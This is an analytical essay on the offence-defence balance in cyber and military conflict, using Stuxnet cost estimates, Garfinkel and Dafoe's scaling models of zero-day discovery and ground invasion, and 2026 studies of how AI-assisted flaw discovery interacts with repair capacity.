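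The size of the gap is much less certain. Slayton calls her figures order-of-magnitude estimates and says she did the analysis largely to show how uncertain any such estimate must be. In his post *Stuxnet*, the security writer Graham Cluley doubted a Dutch press report that the worm cost a billion dollars to develop, which is more than 200 times Malone's figure.

Her explanation also fits the Estonia case. She argues that breaking into information systems can be cheap, but achieving a precise physical effect is much harder. Flooding a website requires little knowledge of the target, so offence could have the advantage in an attack on a bank's website while defence has it in an attack on the bank's power supply. She therefore thinks people should discuss the balance only for particular operations between particular adversaries.

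### The first attack and the next one

Some of the money spent on one attack may also support later ones. The Times of Israel's *Mutually assured cyber destruction?* describes the claim in the documentary *Zero Days* that Stuxnet was a small part of a much wider American programme against Iran. The film's sources said the programme cost hundreds of millions of dollars, perhaps billions. If spies and programmers worked on several operations at once, there is no single correct way to decide how much of their pay to count as a cost of Stuxnet.

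Suppose a government spends $90 million developing an attack and $10 million each time it uses it. The first attack costs $100 million. If the government attacks ten targets, the average cost is $19 million, but an eleventh attack would cost only $10 million. The $100 million is the right figure for judging whether a newcomer could afford to start, and the $10 million for judging whether a government that already has the capability will use it again.

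A later attacker might also have less demanding goals. Schneier on Security's *More on Stuxnet* (2013) quotes an estimate by Ralph Langner, who analysed Stuxnet in detail, that well over half of the worm's development cost went into hiding the attack. The attackers wanted the damage to look like ordinary unreliability. If development cost $300 million, an attacker willing to break the centrifuges openly might have needed less than $150 million.

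Malone argued that attackers in cyberspace never use up their weapons, because they can store a program and reuse it. This is true of the code, but less true of the secret software flaws it relies on. Once Microsoft learned of the flaws that Stuxnet exploited, it could fix them, and the next attacker would have to find others.

### The cost per individual attacker

One defence can also stop many attackers. "Cost per attacker" can mean the defender's cost for each dollar spent on attack or for each individual attacker. The second figure falls as the number of attackers grows, provided the same defence works against all of them.

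Suppose a bank spends $2 million a year on security, and each attacker spends $50,000 and has a 1% chance of getting in, independently of the others.

| Attackers | Defence cost per attacker | Defence dollars per attack dollar | Chance that at least one gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 million | $40 | 1% |
| 10 | $200,000 | $4 | 10% |
| 100 | $20,000 | $0.40 | 63% |

Against one attacker, the bank seems to be losing badly on cost. Against 100, the attackers together spend more than twice as much as the bank, and the bank's cost per attacker looks excellent. But with that many attackers, the bank is more likely than not to suffer a break-in. A low cost per attacker therefore helps the bank only if its defence still works well enough against all of them together.

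The cost per attacker also levels off if each attack uses up some of the defence. If the bank's analysts must spend $5,000 worth of time on each attempt, the cost per attacker is $2 million divided by the number of attackers, plus $5,000, so it never falls below $5,000. It is $25,000 for 100 attackers and $5,200 for 10,000.

Defenders can also share costs, since one software fix can protect every company that uses the program. But each company still has to pay to install the fix. Huntley and Shives point out that patching networks probably costs more than exploiting a flaw, even if finding the flaw costs both sides the same.

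### Counting what the goal is worth

Slayton proposes a different definition of the balance, which is the value of attacking minus its cost, compared with the value of defending minus its cost. If V is value, C is cost, and the subscripts A and D stand for attacker and defender, the comparison is between

V_A − C_A and V_D − C_D.

She estimates that each side valued Iran's nuclear programme at around $10 billion a year. If the attack cost $300 million and the defence $30 million, value minus cost would be $9.70 billion for the attackers and $9.97 billion for the defenders. The attack would have cost ten times as much as the defence, but the two results differ by less than 3%. She concludes that neither side's leaders were likely to be focused on costs.

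This comparison treats Stuxnet as if it could have ended the programme, although Slayton herself puts the delay at less than three months. If a year of the programme was worth $10 billion, a three-month delay was worth at most $2.5 billion. That is much more than $300 million, but a delay of less than about 11 days would have been worth less than that. The attackers also had to decide before they knew how well the worm would work, so the relevant value is their expected gain.

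Including value helps predict whether a government will attack, but it is less useful for judging a technology because the answer changes with the target. The same $300 million operation would be a bad bargain against a factory worth $50 million, although the attack would be no harder. But as she warns, a cost ratio that favours defence should not reassure the people who run power grids, because a determined enemy may be willing to pay.

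### One unusual case

In *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace* (2017), Brandon Valeriano, a cyber conflict scholar then at the Marine Corps University, welcomed the challenge to the idea that cyberattack is easy, but objected to the evidence. He thought Stuxnet was probably an outlier, and contrasted the enormous operation with the rather cheap measures protecting the isolated plant. He also doubted that offence-defence theory was a good foundation, partly because it is hard to say which weapons are offensive.

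Slayton replied that researchers study the Cuban missile crisis and Chernobyl because they were important, even though they were not typical. She added that Stuxnet did physical damage through computers, which many states want to do, and that Russia had since caused blackouts in Ukraine by similar means. On weapons, she said her argument was about skills, which attackers and defenders largely share. This is a good defence of studying Stuxnet, and one case is enough to refute the claim that attack is always cheaper. But Valeriano is right that one case cannot establish how expensive such attacks usually are.

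They also disagreed about whether better data are possible. Valeriano thought researchers could estimate the chances of success from public breaches and wargames. Slayton answered that companies and governments hide many breaches, and that successful intruders rarely reveal their failed attempts, which are part of the cost. She had asked an organiser of the National Security Agency's Cyber Defense Exercise how many attempts a successful breach takes. The organisers did not record this number because doing so would distract the participants, and they did not think the exercise was realistic enough to provide good data.

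Lynn-Jones's imagined army exercise would face the same doubts about realism. But an exercise designed for measurement could fix the practical problem of missing records by logging every attempt and how long it took. Such an exercise would give better evidence about breaking into ordinary networks than about operations like Stuxnet, where so much of the work is espionage.

### Money, capabilities or sacrifice

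Two analysts who agreed on every item could still choose different units. Garfinkel and Dafoe list three: money, capabilities and the utility each side gives up. They think no single unit is best for every purpose, and Stuxnet is a good example of why.

A dollar buys more engineering work in some countries than in others. Suppose each side employs 100 equally good engineers, at $150,000 each in the United States and $30,000 each in Iran. The attackers then spend five times as much as the defenders for the same capability. An analyst should count engineers to find out how hard the attack is, and dollars to find out what the American government will pay.

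Counting capabilities requires a way to compare different kinds of capability. For ground invasions, Garfinkel and Dafoe mention Armored Division Equivalents, a scale for adding up different kinds of ground forces. Cyber conflict has no obvious equivalent, since nobody knows how to weigh system administrators against zero-days.

Share of national income is a rough substitute for utility. Malone gives the 2010 output of the United States as $14.6 trillion and that of Iran as $331 billion. If the Americans had paid the whole $300 million for the attack, it would have cost them about 0.002% of a year's output. A $30 million defence would have cost Iran about 0.009%, a share more than four times as large, even though the attack cost ten times as many dollars.

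## What happens when both sides double their spending

A cost ratio like Malone's describes a contest at one level of spending, but military and security budgets often grow on both sides at once. In their 2019 paper, Garfinkel and Dafoe ask whether it becomes easier or harder for one country to invade its neighbour when both double the size of their armies. They ask the same question about hackers and security teams, missiles and missile defences, terrorist groups and the agencies that pursue them, and biological weapons and biosecurity. Scholars of international security had given the question little attention, although one standard definition of the balance already rested on an assumed answer.

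That definition is Lynn-Jones's constant ratio, which cannot describe a country that is easy to invade when both armies are small but hard to invade when both are large. Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio can describe such a country because it can change as the defender's forces grow, although they did not draw attention to this.

### Two ways to follow the balance as spending grows

Garfinkel and Dafoe define two metrics, both of which start from the defender's investment, D. The ratio-for-success is

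R(D) = D / (the smallest A for which F(A, D) = S*),

where S* is the level of success the attacker wants. This is the break-even ratio turned upside down, so a larger value means an easier attack.

The success-from-a-ratio fixes the ratio of spending and lets the success vary:

S(D) = F(D/R*, D),

where R* is a chosen ratio of defence spending to attack spending. If R* = 1, both sides spend the same. If R* = 2, the attacker has half the defender's budget. This metric generalises Van Evera's question about how likely an aggressor would be to conquer a state with comparable resources.

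The US Army could measure both the ratio-for-success and how it changes with spending by running Lynn-Jones's imagined exercise at two sizes. Suppose attackers need $300 million to beat a $100 million defence 90% of the time. Dividing defence spending by attack spending gives a ratio-for-success of 1/3. If the army then gives the defenders $200 million and the attackers need $600 million, the ratio is still 1/3, so size has made no difference. If the attackers need only $500 million, the ratio rises to 0.4, which Garfinkel and Dafoe would call offensive scaling. If they need $800 million, it falls to 0.25, which is defensive scaling.

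To measure success-from-a-ratio, the army could give each side $100 million, count the attackers' wins, and repeat the exercise with $200 million each. A fall in the attackers' win rate from 40% to 30% would be defensive scaling. This version is easier to run because it doesn't require finding the budget at which the attackers win 90% of the time.

The doubling test compares F(A, D) with F(2A, 2D). Its result may hold only near the spending levels the analyst tested. For example, in Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple models of ground invasions and of the search for zero-days, increasing both sides' investment first helps the attacker and later helps the defender, a pattern called offensive-then-defensive scaling.

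There is little evidence from real conflicts, because no two wars differ only in size. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention Dominic Johnson and Niall MacKay's suggestion that defence may be harder in conflicts between small-scale societies, such as hunter-gatherer groups, than in conflicts between countries. That would fit defensive scaling, but hunter-gatherer groups and countries differ in much more than size.

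### The half-built wall

Garfinkel and Dafoe's simplest illustration is a defender who builds a wall along its border. The attacker can go through any gap, so a full wall is much more than twice as hard to overcome as a wall along half the border. Suppose the full wall costs $1 billion, and an attacker needs $100 million to march through a gap but $3 billion to breach the full wall.

| Spent on the wall | Border covered | Least the attacker must spend | Ratio-for-success | Attack with a budget equal to the defender's |
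|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 million | A quarter | $100 million | 2.5 | Succeeds |
| $500 million | Half | $100 million | 5 | Succeeds |
| $1 billion | All | $3 billion | 1/3 | Fails |

Doubling the spending from $500 million to $1 billion makes the attack 30 times as expensive. The earlier doubling, from $250 million to $500 million, bought the defender no protection, so the ratio-for-success moved towards offence. The success-from-a-ratio stayed the same because the attacker could get in either way. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the two metrics to move together in most cases, but an analyst should still say which one a result refers to.

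Garfinkel and Dafoe's historical example is the German invasion of France in 1940. The Maginot Line, France's chain of fortifications, covered part of its eastern border but not the border with Belgium, and Germany took advantage of the gap. Historical accounts suggest that cost was a significant reason for leaving it open. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources. This depends on France using the extra money to close the gap. If France had spent it on something else, Germany could have sent twice as many divisions through Belgium.

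### Who is ahead and whom growth helps

The doubling test measures how the balance changes with scale. It does not measure who has the advantage. In the ratio-form contest, doubling both sides' spending gives

2θA / (2θA + 2D) = θA / (θA + D).

Doubling both budgets doesn't change the attacker's chance of winning, whatever the value of θ, because the twos cancel. If θ = 4, an attacker who matches the defender's budget wins 80% of the time, whether each side spends $10 million or $10 billion. If θ = 1/4, the same attacker wins 20% of the time at any scale. The doubling test shows no change in either case, so it would wrongly classify a technology as neutral even if attackers won 80% of the time on equal budgets.

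Under the ratio form, doubling both sides' spending leaves each side's chance of winning unchanged. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, call this property homogeneity of degree zero and think its convenience probably explains the formula's popularity. An analyst who assumes the ratio form learns nothing about the technology from finding that scale makes no difference, because the formula guarantees that result.

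Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to suit wars fought under nearly ideal conditions, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. He thought his difference formula, in which doubling both sides' spending helps whichever side is already ahead, would fit better where the losing side has refuges, information is poor and the winner gets tired or distracted. On one of the difference curves he plots, a side that invests 40 units against 20 wins about 69% of the time, and doubling both investments raises that to about 83%. If both sides invest equally, doubling leaves the odds even, so the result of a doubling test can depend on the initial spending ratio.

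A small change to the ratio form also makes scale matter. Jia and colleagues discuss a version with a constant added to the bottom of the fraction, which allows for a draw, and suggest thinking of the constant as a fixed effort by nature. Suppose a sea crossing protects a country as well as $10 billion of extra forces would, however large the two armies are. With spending in billions of dollars and θ = 1, the invader's chance of success is

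A / (A + D + 10).

The invader's chance of winning is 25% if each side spends $5 billion and 33% if each spends $10 billion. Raising both budgets equally always helps the invader here, because the sea matters less as the armies get larger, but an invader with the same budget as the defender never reaches a 50% chance.

Either side can therefore be ahead while growth helps either side.

| | Growth helps the attacker | Growth helps the defender |
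|---|---|---|
| **Attacker ahead at equal spending** | Looking for zero-days in software full of undiscovered flaws | Marching through the gap in a half-built wall |
| **Defender ahead at equal spending** | Invading across a sea that gives fixed protection | Attacking a short front that the defender can almost fill with troops |

The country with half a wall and the country with a short front would both get a reassuring result from the doubling test, even though the country with half a wall could be invaded now. The country behind the sea would get a worrying result while it was still fairly safe. It would have good reason to seek an early limit on both sides' forces, whereas the country with half a wall would be better off if both sides kept spending until its wall was finished.

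People often combine claims about which side is ahead today with claims about which side a technology will help more. On biosecurity, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage and that AI may tilt the balance further. These two claims need separate evidence, because attackers could be ahead today even if AI will help defenders more.

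Moorhouse's claim that bioweapons are more offence-dominant than fighter planes is about which side is ahead. The doubling test, which he listed as a possible measure, cannot settle that claim, but it could show whether growing investment in pathogens and biosecurity would make the problem worse. Garfinkel and Dafoe left that case for future work, along with phishing, blockades, aerial bombing and terrorism.

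### Three routes from technology to the balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish three ways technology can affect the balance between attack and defence. It can create a new form of conflict, as computers did with cyberattacks. It can change the contest success function of an existing form of conflict, so that the same investments lead to different results. According to the conventional view, for example, an attacker would have done better with the weapons of the mid-nineteenth century than with those of the early twentieth, even if the armies were the same size. Finally, it can increase each side's effective investment, either by making countries richer or by making each dollar buy more.

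Garfinkel and Dafoe think scholars have understandably neglected the effect of larger investments. Most work on the offence-defence balance dealt with ground invasions and often measured armies by counting soldiers. Technology does not increase the number of soldiers as directly as it increases the number of drones or the number of software flaws someone can find. New weapons also kept changing the contest success function, which made the effects of scale harder to see.

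A fall in the price of a capability has the same effect as extra spending. Suppose it costs $1 million to check a million lines of code for flaws, and a new tool halves the price for everyone. An attacker and a defender who each spend $10 million can now check 20 million lines each instead of 10 million, just as if each had spent $20 million at the old price. If doubling both budgets would have helped the attacker, the tool will help the attacker by the same amount.

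Whether the tool appears to change the contest success function depends on how an analyst measures investment. If the measure is dollars, spending has stayed the same while the attacker's success has changed, so the analyst may conclude that the function changed. If the measure is lines of code, the function is the same and the investments are larger. Both descriptions are correct, but only the second lets the analyst use a doubling test to predict the tool's effect. The prediction also requires that the tool provide more of the same capability. If the tool makes attackers and defenders find the same flaws more often, it changes the function as well, and Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that change to favour the defender.

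The example assumes that neither side changes its budget when the price falls. This is true in equilibrium in the ratio-form contest with θ = 1, where each side's spending depends on the value of the target and not on the price of capability. Halving the price therefore exactly doubles each side's capability. In other contests the budgets could change. For instance, if cheaper concrete lets a country finish its wall, its enemy may give up on invading and spend nothing.

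Garfinkel and Dafoe expect scale to matter more as conflict becomes more automated, because an extra copy of a program costs very little and the price of computing keeps falling. They cite the military analyst Paul Scharre's suggestion that countries may one day deploy swarms of billions of drones. A thousandfold fall in price has the same effect as doubling spending about ten times. That could take a contest past the point where growth stops helping the attacker and starts helping the defender, if the contest has such a point.

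### When the two sides do not grow together

The doubling test assumes that both sides grow by the same proportion, but who has access to a tool can matter more than scale. Suppose an attack has even odds in the ratio-form contest, and a new tool doubles the capability of whoever has it. The attack then succeeds 67% of the time if only attackers get the tool, 33% if only defenders do, and 50% if both do.

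Some defenders also have little security capacity for a tool to multiply. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* objects that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result is relevant only if companies invest in defence. A tool that doubles what a security team can do doesn't help a company without a security team, but it still helps the company's attackers.

A defender that doubles its budget may not double its protection. Suppose a company raises its security spending from $2 million to $4 million while the number of systems it must protect grows from 10 to 40. Spending per system falls from $200,000 to $100,000. In *The Adversarial Discount*'s model, a large company that keeps spreading its defence over more systems in this way can become about as likely to suffer a breach as if it had no effective defence. The problem disappears if everything the company learns from an attack on one system helps it detect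 attacks on the others.

When budgets grow at different rates, an analyst can separate the effects of scale and the changing ratio. In the sea crossing example, each side starts by spending $10 billion, then the defender's budget doubles to $20 billion while the invader's quadruples to $40 billion. Doubling both budgets raises the invader's chance from 33% to 40%, and doubling the invader's budget again raises it to 57%. Scale therefore accounts for about 7 percentage points of the increase, and the invader's faster growth for about 17.

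Fixed delays are a more serious problem for the test because they can affect the result even if both sides get the same tools and money. Suppose a flaw in hospital software becomes public. Attackers need 30 days to work out how to exploit it. The developer needs 10 days to write a repair, and hospitals need another 20 to test and install it. Now suppose AI speeds up the programming on both sides but not the testing and installation.

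| Speed of programming | Attackers ready after | Hospitals protected after | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 30 days | 30 days | 0 |
| Twice as fast | 15 days | 25 days | 10 |
| Ten times as fast | 3 days | 21 days | 18 |

Hospitals could shorten the delay by hiring more technicians, but they may still have to wait until they can safely turn a machine off. The delay matters much less for flaws that the developer finds before releasing the software, because hospitals then have nothing to reinstall.

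*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models discovery and repair as separate capabilities, each with its own price, and the chance of a compromise depends on their product. If that chance starts at 50%, doubling the defender's discovery rate reduces it to about 29%, and doubling the repair rate as well deters the attack. These figures hold the attacker's capabilities constant, so they don't test what happens when both sides double their spending, but they show how much a defender can lose when repair doesn't keep up with discovery.

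Garfinkel and Dafoe's general model cannot represent a race between attack and repair, because both sides apply all their investments in a single round. They acknowledge this limitation and suggest that adding more rounds would not usually change the pattern of scaling, though they had not explored the idea in depth. The hospital example is a reason to doubt that suggestion, because faster programming makes the hospitals steadily worse off and never starts to help them.

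Attackers can face fixed delays too. Better programming tools would not have made the spies who learned how Natanz ran its centrifuges much faster. If the attackers in the hospital example needed 20 days of spying and 10 days of programming, faster programming would help both sides equally, and the hospitals would have their repair in time however fast the programming became.

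## Why growth first helps attackers and later defenders

Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of zero-days and ground invasions produce offensive-then-defensive scaling for the same reason. When both sides have little to spend, most of the places where an attack could succeed are poorly protected, and growth on both sides lets the attacker exploit more of them. But the number of these places is limited, so a defender whose budget keeps growing eventually protects them all.

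### Two searches for the same flaws

In the zero-day model, a defender's software contains N flaws and both sides look for them. The defender repairs the flaws it finds, and the attacker can use any flaw that it finds and the defender misses. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides search independently, that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and that each unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none remain. The expected number of zero-days is then

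F(A, D) = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the fraction is the share of all flaws that the defender misses. The "min" stops either side from finding more flaws than exist. The results below assume ten flaws and equal effort.

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender misses | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
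| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 60% | 2.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

Doubling both sides' effort from 1 unit to 2 helps the attacker, because the two rarely find the same flaw. Doubling it from 4 units to 8 helps the defender. The attacker finds twice as many flaws, but the share that the defender misses falls by two-thirds.

Zero-days peak when each side has found half the flaws. The result of the doubling test changes sooner, when each side starts with a third of them, because doubling from there takes both sides past the peak. Passing the peak doesn't by itself make the defender safer than it was at the beginning. With eight units of effort, it faces the same 1.6 zero-days as with two. If each side starts by finding 10% of the flaws, the defender is no safer than it was then until each has found more than 90%.

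The break-even ratio moves in the same way. To find one zero-day on average, the attacker must spend 1.1 units of effort if the defender spends 1, 2 units if the defender spends 5, and 10 units if the defender spends 9. The ratio of attacker to defender effort therefore falls from 1.1 to 0.4, then rises back to 1.1. If the defender spends more than 9 units, the attacker finds fewer than one zero-day on average, however much they search.

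The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers are unlikely to have found the flaws that defenders find, so defensive searching does little to reduce the attackers' supply. The model supports this conclusion when N is large and effort is small. If software has 1,000 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker keeps an average of 9.9 of its 10. Doubling both efforts raises that to 19.6 of 20. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered Ablon and Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) the most sophisticated analysis of rediscovery. It supported Rescorla's claim without settling it.

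### Two armies on one front

In the invasion model, an attacker tries to break through a front with N points where it might strike. The defender can't tell where the attack will come, so it does best to spread its army evenly across them. The attacker does best to send M, the largest force that can usefully fight at one point, to as many points as it can. In a larger force, soldiers and vehicles get in each other's way and make easier targets for artillery.

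To break through at a point, the attacker must destroy every defender there, and it loses B units for each unit it destroys. Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that all points are alike and that no reinforcements arrive during the battle. They measure success by the size of the force that gets through:

F(A, D) = the sum, over points i = 1 to N, of max(0, aᵢ − B × min(M, D/N)),

where aᵢ = max(0, min(M, A − M(i − 1))) is the attacker's force at point i. The table uses ten points, a breakthrough requirement of 2:1 and a maximum concentration of 1.

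| Size of each army | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Attacker's loss at each | Force that breaks through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 1.0 | 0 |

Doubling both armies from 1 unit to 2 helps the attacker, but doubling them again to 4 helps the defender. A defender with 5 units can stop an army of any size, because the attacker would need more than one unit at a single point to get through, and only one fits.

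This result depends heavily on the limit M. Without it, the attacker would send its whole army to a single point, 80% would get through at every scale, and growth would always help the attacker. The breakthrough requirement determines how soon the defender can seal the front, and the defender's 2:1 advantage at each point halves the army it needs to do so. With a 1:1 requirement, these whole-number army sizes would give the same results as the zero-day model, with a peak at 5 units and complete safety only at 10.

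The military writer Basil Liddell Hart had already reached a similar conclusion in 1960. He argued that a defender needs a certain number of troops per mile to cover a front without serious gaps, and that below this number an attacker can concentrate on the weak points. Mearsheimer and others later used the idea to estimate how large an army NATO would need to stop a Soviet invasion. In 1991 Biddle and colleagues built a much more complicated model, with several dozen parameters, in which the attacker's ability to take territory rises and falls in the same way. This is some evidence that the pattern doesn't result from the simplicity of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, although it comes only from another model.

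Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with the Allied landing in Normandy in 1944. The Allies ran a long disinformation campaign about where they would land, which made Germany spread its forces over many possible sites. This let the Allies outnumber the defenders on the beaches they chose. They also seem to have concentrated nearly as many troops there as they could usefully deploy, with congestion on Sword Beach in particular. If both sides had had far larger forces, Germany might have defended every plausible site comfortably. With far smaller forces, the Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve anything on the mainland. Nobody can check either claim, but the landing shows that surprise and crowding, the main ingredients of the model, can matter in a real invasion.

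### Four conditions

Garfinkel and Dafoe then generalise. They treat a target as an attack surface made up of separate attack vectors, such as points on a front or flaws in a program. Each side's spending gives it some coverage of each vector, up to a maximum. They identify four conditions that together are enough to produce offensive-then-defensive scaling:

- Local defence superiority: an attack through any one vector achieves almost nothing if the defender has covered that vector fully.
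- Defensive saturation: at some level of spending, the defender covers every vector fully.
- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of spending, the attacker is likely to have much better coverage than the defender of at least one vector, and so to succeed there.
- Aggregative success: the whole attack achieves almost nothing if it fails at every vector, and achieves something significant if it succeeds at one.

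If both sides' spending grows in a fixed ratio, the attacker's success must first rise and then fall. At zero spending the attacker achieves nothing. At some higher level it finds a gap, and success there is enough to make the whole attack worthwhile. At a still higher level the defender has covered every vector, so the attack fails.

The argument allows the attacker's success to rise and fall more than once as armies grow. In the invasion example, 1.2 units get through with armies of 2, only 1.0 with armies of 2.5, and 1.2 again with armies of 3. In the middle case, the extra half-unit is just enough to destroy the defenders at a third point, with nothing left over to advance. An analyst who finds that a little growth helped the defender therefore can't assume that a little more would help too.

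The next table changes the zero-day model in three ways, removing the conditions one at a time to show what each contributes. It gives the number of flaws the attacker can use when both sides spend the same amount.

| Version of the model | 1 unit | 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Defender repairs only half the flaws it finds | 0.95 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 3.75 | 4.8 | 5 |
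| Defender must watch flaws and can watch only three | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 7 |
| Both sides always find the same flaws | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the defender repairs only half the flaws it knows about, local defence superiority disappears, because a known flaw may still let the attacker in. Growth then helps the attacker all the way to 10 units. The same happens if the defender can watch only three flaws, which removes defensive saturation. If both sides always find the same flaws, an attacker that spends as much as the defender has no gaps to exploit and gains nothing. An attacker that spends twice as much would still find extra flaws, and its gains would again rise and then fall.

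Whether success is aggregative depends on what the attacker needs. The expected number of zero-days is a good measure for an attacker who can use each flaw against a different victim. An attacker who wants to get into one network may need only one flaw, though Stuxnet used four zero-days in Windows. Suppose again that the software has ten flaws, and that any one of them is enough.

| Flaws each side finds | Chance of at least one zero-day | Chance of at least four |
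|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 0% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 7% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 10% |
| 8 | 98% | 0% |
| 9 | 90% | 0% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% |

If the attacker needs only one flaw, growth gives the defender almost no protection until the defender has found nearly all of them. If the attacker needs four flaws, it has a chance only in the middle of the range. The second case violates aggregative success, because a single zero-day is useless, yet the attacker's chances still rise and then fall. So the four conditions are sufficient for this pattern but not necessary.

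Aggregative success can also fail because small chances of a breach add up. If a company has 10,000 entry points and an attacker has a one-in-10,000 chance at each, the attacker has a 63% chance of getting through at least one.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) generalises this imbalance as "OR-of-ANDs". A path into a network works only if every step on it works, but the attacker needs only one working path, while the defender has to account for all of them. The number of paths grows much faster than the number of machines. Ten machines allow 720 ordered paths through three of them, and twenty allow 6,840. The defender can still hope to reach saturation because repairing one machine closes every path through it, so a defender that can repair all twenty machines doesn't need to check the 6,840 paths separately.

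### Plugging, watching and judging

Whether better searching eventually helps the defender depends on whether the defender can repair the flaws it finds or can only watch them, and this is true well beyond software. A repaired flaw stays repaired, so defensive work accumulates, while a flaw that can only be watched needs attention for as long as the threat lasts. A museum can brick up an unneeded door and move on to the next one, but it needs a guard at every door it must keep open. If the museum and thieves both learn from a better survey of 20 more entrances that must stay open, and the museum can't hire more guards, the thieves gain more.

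Forgery contests divide in a similar way. Some defenders can check an item against a fact that the forger doesn't control. For example, a company can check an invoice against its own record of what it ordered, so a more polished fake doesn't help the forger. Better checking tools help this defender, and a perfect tool would stop every forgery.

Other defenders can only judge whether an item looks genuine, and the forger can use the same tool. Suppose a filter catches 90% of fraudulent emails. A fraudster who also has the filter can test drafts privately and send only those that pass, which takes ten drafts on average for each success. If the filter catches 99%, the average rises to 100 drafts, which is a real obstacle for a person writing each one but a small one for a program. The forger can also use the improved filter to learn what to fix, so equal access to better tools may never begin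 to favour the defence.

### Overlapping discoveries and harder searches

Garfinkel and Dafoe examined each simplifying assumption in an appendix. They report that the basic mechanism holds for invasions when the model includes reinforcements and a more realistic rule for casualties, and for zero-days when it includes correlated discoveries and diminishing returns to effort. These changes can still move the turning point a long way, or hide it.

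Correlation between the flaws each side finds favours the defender. If there is an even chance that both sides find exactly the same flaws, and they otherwise search independently, expected zero-days halve at every level of effort. A new tool that doubled both sides' efforts from 2 units to 4 would raise expected zero-days from 1.6 to 2.4 if the searches stayed independent, but would lower them to 1.2 if it also introduced this much correlation. This is why Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous.

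In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin (2026) thinks that attackers and defenders who review the same code with the same AI model would probably find much the same flaws. Fuzzing, an older automated method that feeds a program many unusual inputs to see whether it fails, also produces highly correlated results when both sides set it up the same way. But attackers can try to avoid this overlap, and Chauvin notes that with fuzzing they do so by concentrating on code they know nobody has fuzzed.

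Diminishing returns delay the defender's gains. Suppose each unit of effort finds a tenth of the remaining flaws, so the first unit finds one flaw and later units find fewer. The expected number of zero-days still rises and then falls, but it peaks between 6 and 7 units of effort on each side instead of at 5. Getting it below one takes about 21 units on each side instead of 9.

### New flaws and unfinished repairs

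The assumption that nobody adds new flaws is harder to justify. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* objects that systems usually keep changing, since companies add features, suppliers change their code and even repairs can introduce flaws. Faulty repairs alone need not prevent saturation. If one in five repairs creates a new flaw, a defender needs 12.5 repairs on average to eliminate ten original flaws and those the repairs introduce. A constant supply of new software does prevent saturation, because it keeps adding flaws for the defender to repair.

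The rise and fall can still occur in that case. Suppose developers add 100 flaws a year, and users replace each piece of software after five years on average, which removes its flaws. Both sides take the same average time to find any given flaw, and the defender immediately repairs any it finds. The table shows how many zero-days the attacker typically holds once the numbers stabilise.

| Average time for each side to find a flaw | Zero-days the attacker holds |
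|---|---|
| 20 years | 67 |
| 10 years | 83 |
| 5 years | 83 |
| 2.5 years | 67 |
| 1 year | 38 |
| 6 months | 22 |

Doubling the speed of both searches helps the attacker at the top of the table and the defender further down. New flaws rule out complete safety, because the attacker always finds some before the defender does. When both searches are fast, the attacker finds close to half of the new flaws first, and speeding up both searches further barely changes that share. The defender still gains from the extra speed because each zero-day lasts for less time.

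*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) reaches a different result by assuming that AI also makes flaws arrive faster. When arrivals, attacks and repairs all speed up fourfold, the average number of open flaws stays the same, but successful attacks happen four times as often. The average stays the same because all three rates are assumed to rise equally, just as the ratio-form contest guarantees that scale has no effect. If only attackers use AI, the number of open flaws rises substantially.

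Repair can be slower than discovery, which is a more serious problem for the original model. Suppose the defender repairs a fixed share of the flaws it finds. If it repairs three-quarters of them, the attacker's supply of usable flaws peaks when each side has found two-thirds of the total, and a quarter of all flaws remain usable even after both have found everything. If it repairs half or fewer, growth never helps the defender. Anthropic's 2026 project to find flaws with AI had an early count of 75 repairs for 530 reported flaws, according to Futurum Group's *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend*, though many other repairs may have been unfinished at the time.

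*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) distinguishes a temporary shortage of repair capacity from a permanent one. In its model, the pool of hidden flaws grows as developers add flaws and shrinks as people find or remove them. Discovered flaws join a repair queue, and engineers can repair only so many at a time. The queue stays under control in the long run only if flaws join it more slowly, on average, than engineers can repair them.

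Suppose developers add 20 flaws a month, a security team finds 10% of the hidden flaws each month, and engineers can repair 25 a month. The number of hidden flaws settles at 200, with 20 discoveries a month and no queue for repair. A tool that doubles the speed of searching will eventually reduce the hidden flaws to 100, again with 20 discoveries a month. But at first the team finds flaws at a rate of 40 a month, faster than engineers can repair them. The queue grows to about 40 flaws after seven months and takes about 20 months from the tool's introduction to clear. If attackers learn of the flaws in the queue, the tool could put the company in more danger for over a year before making it safer.

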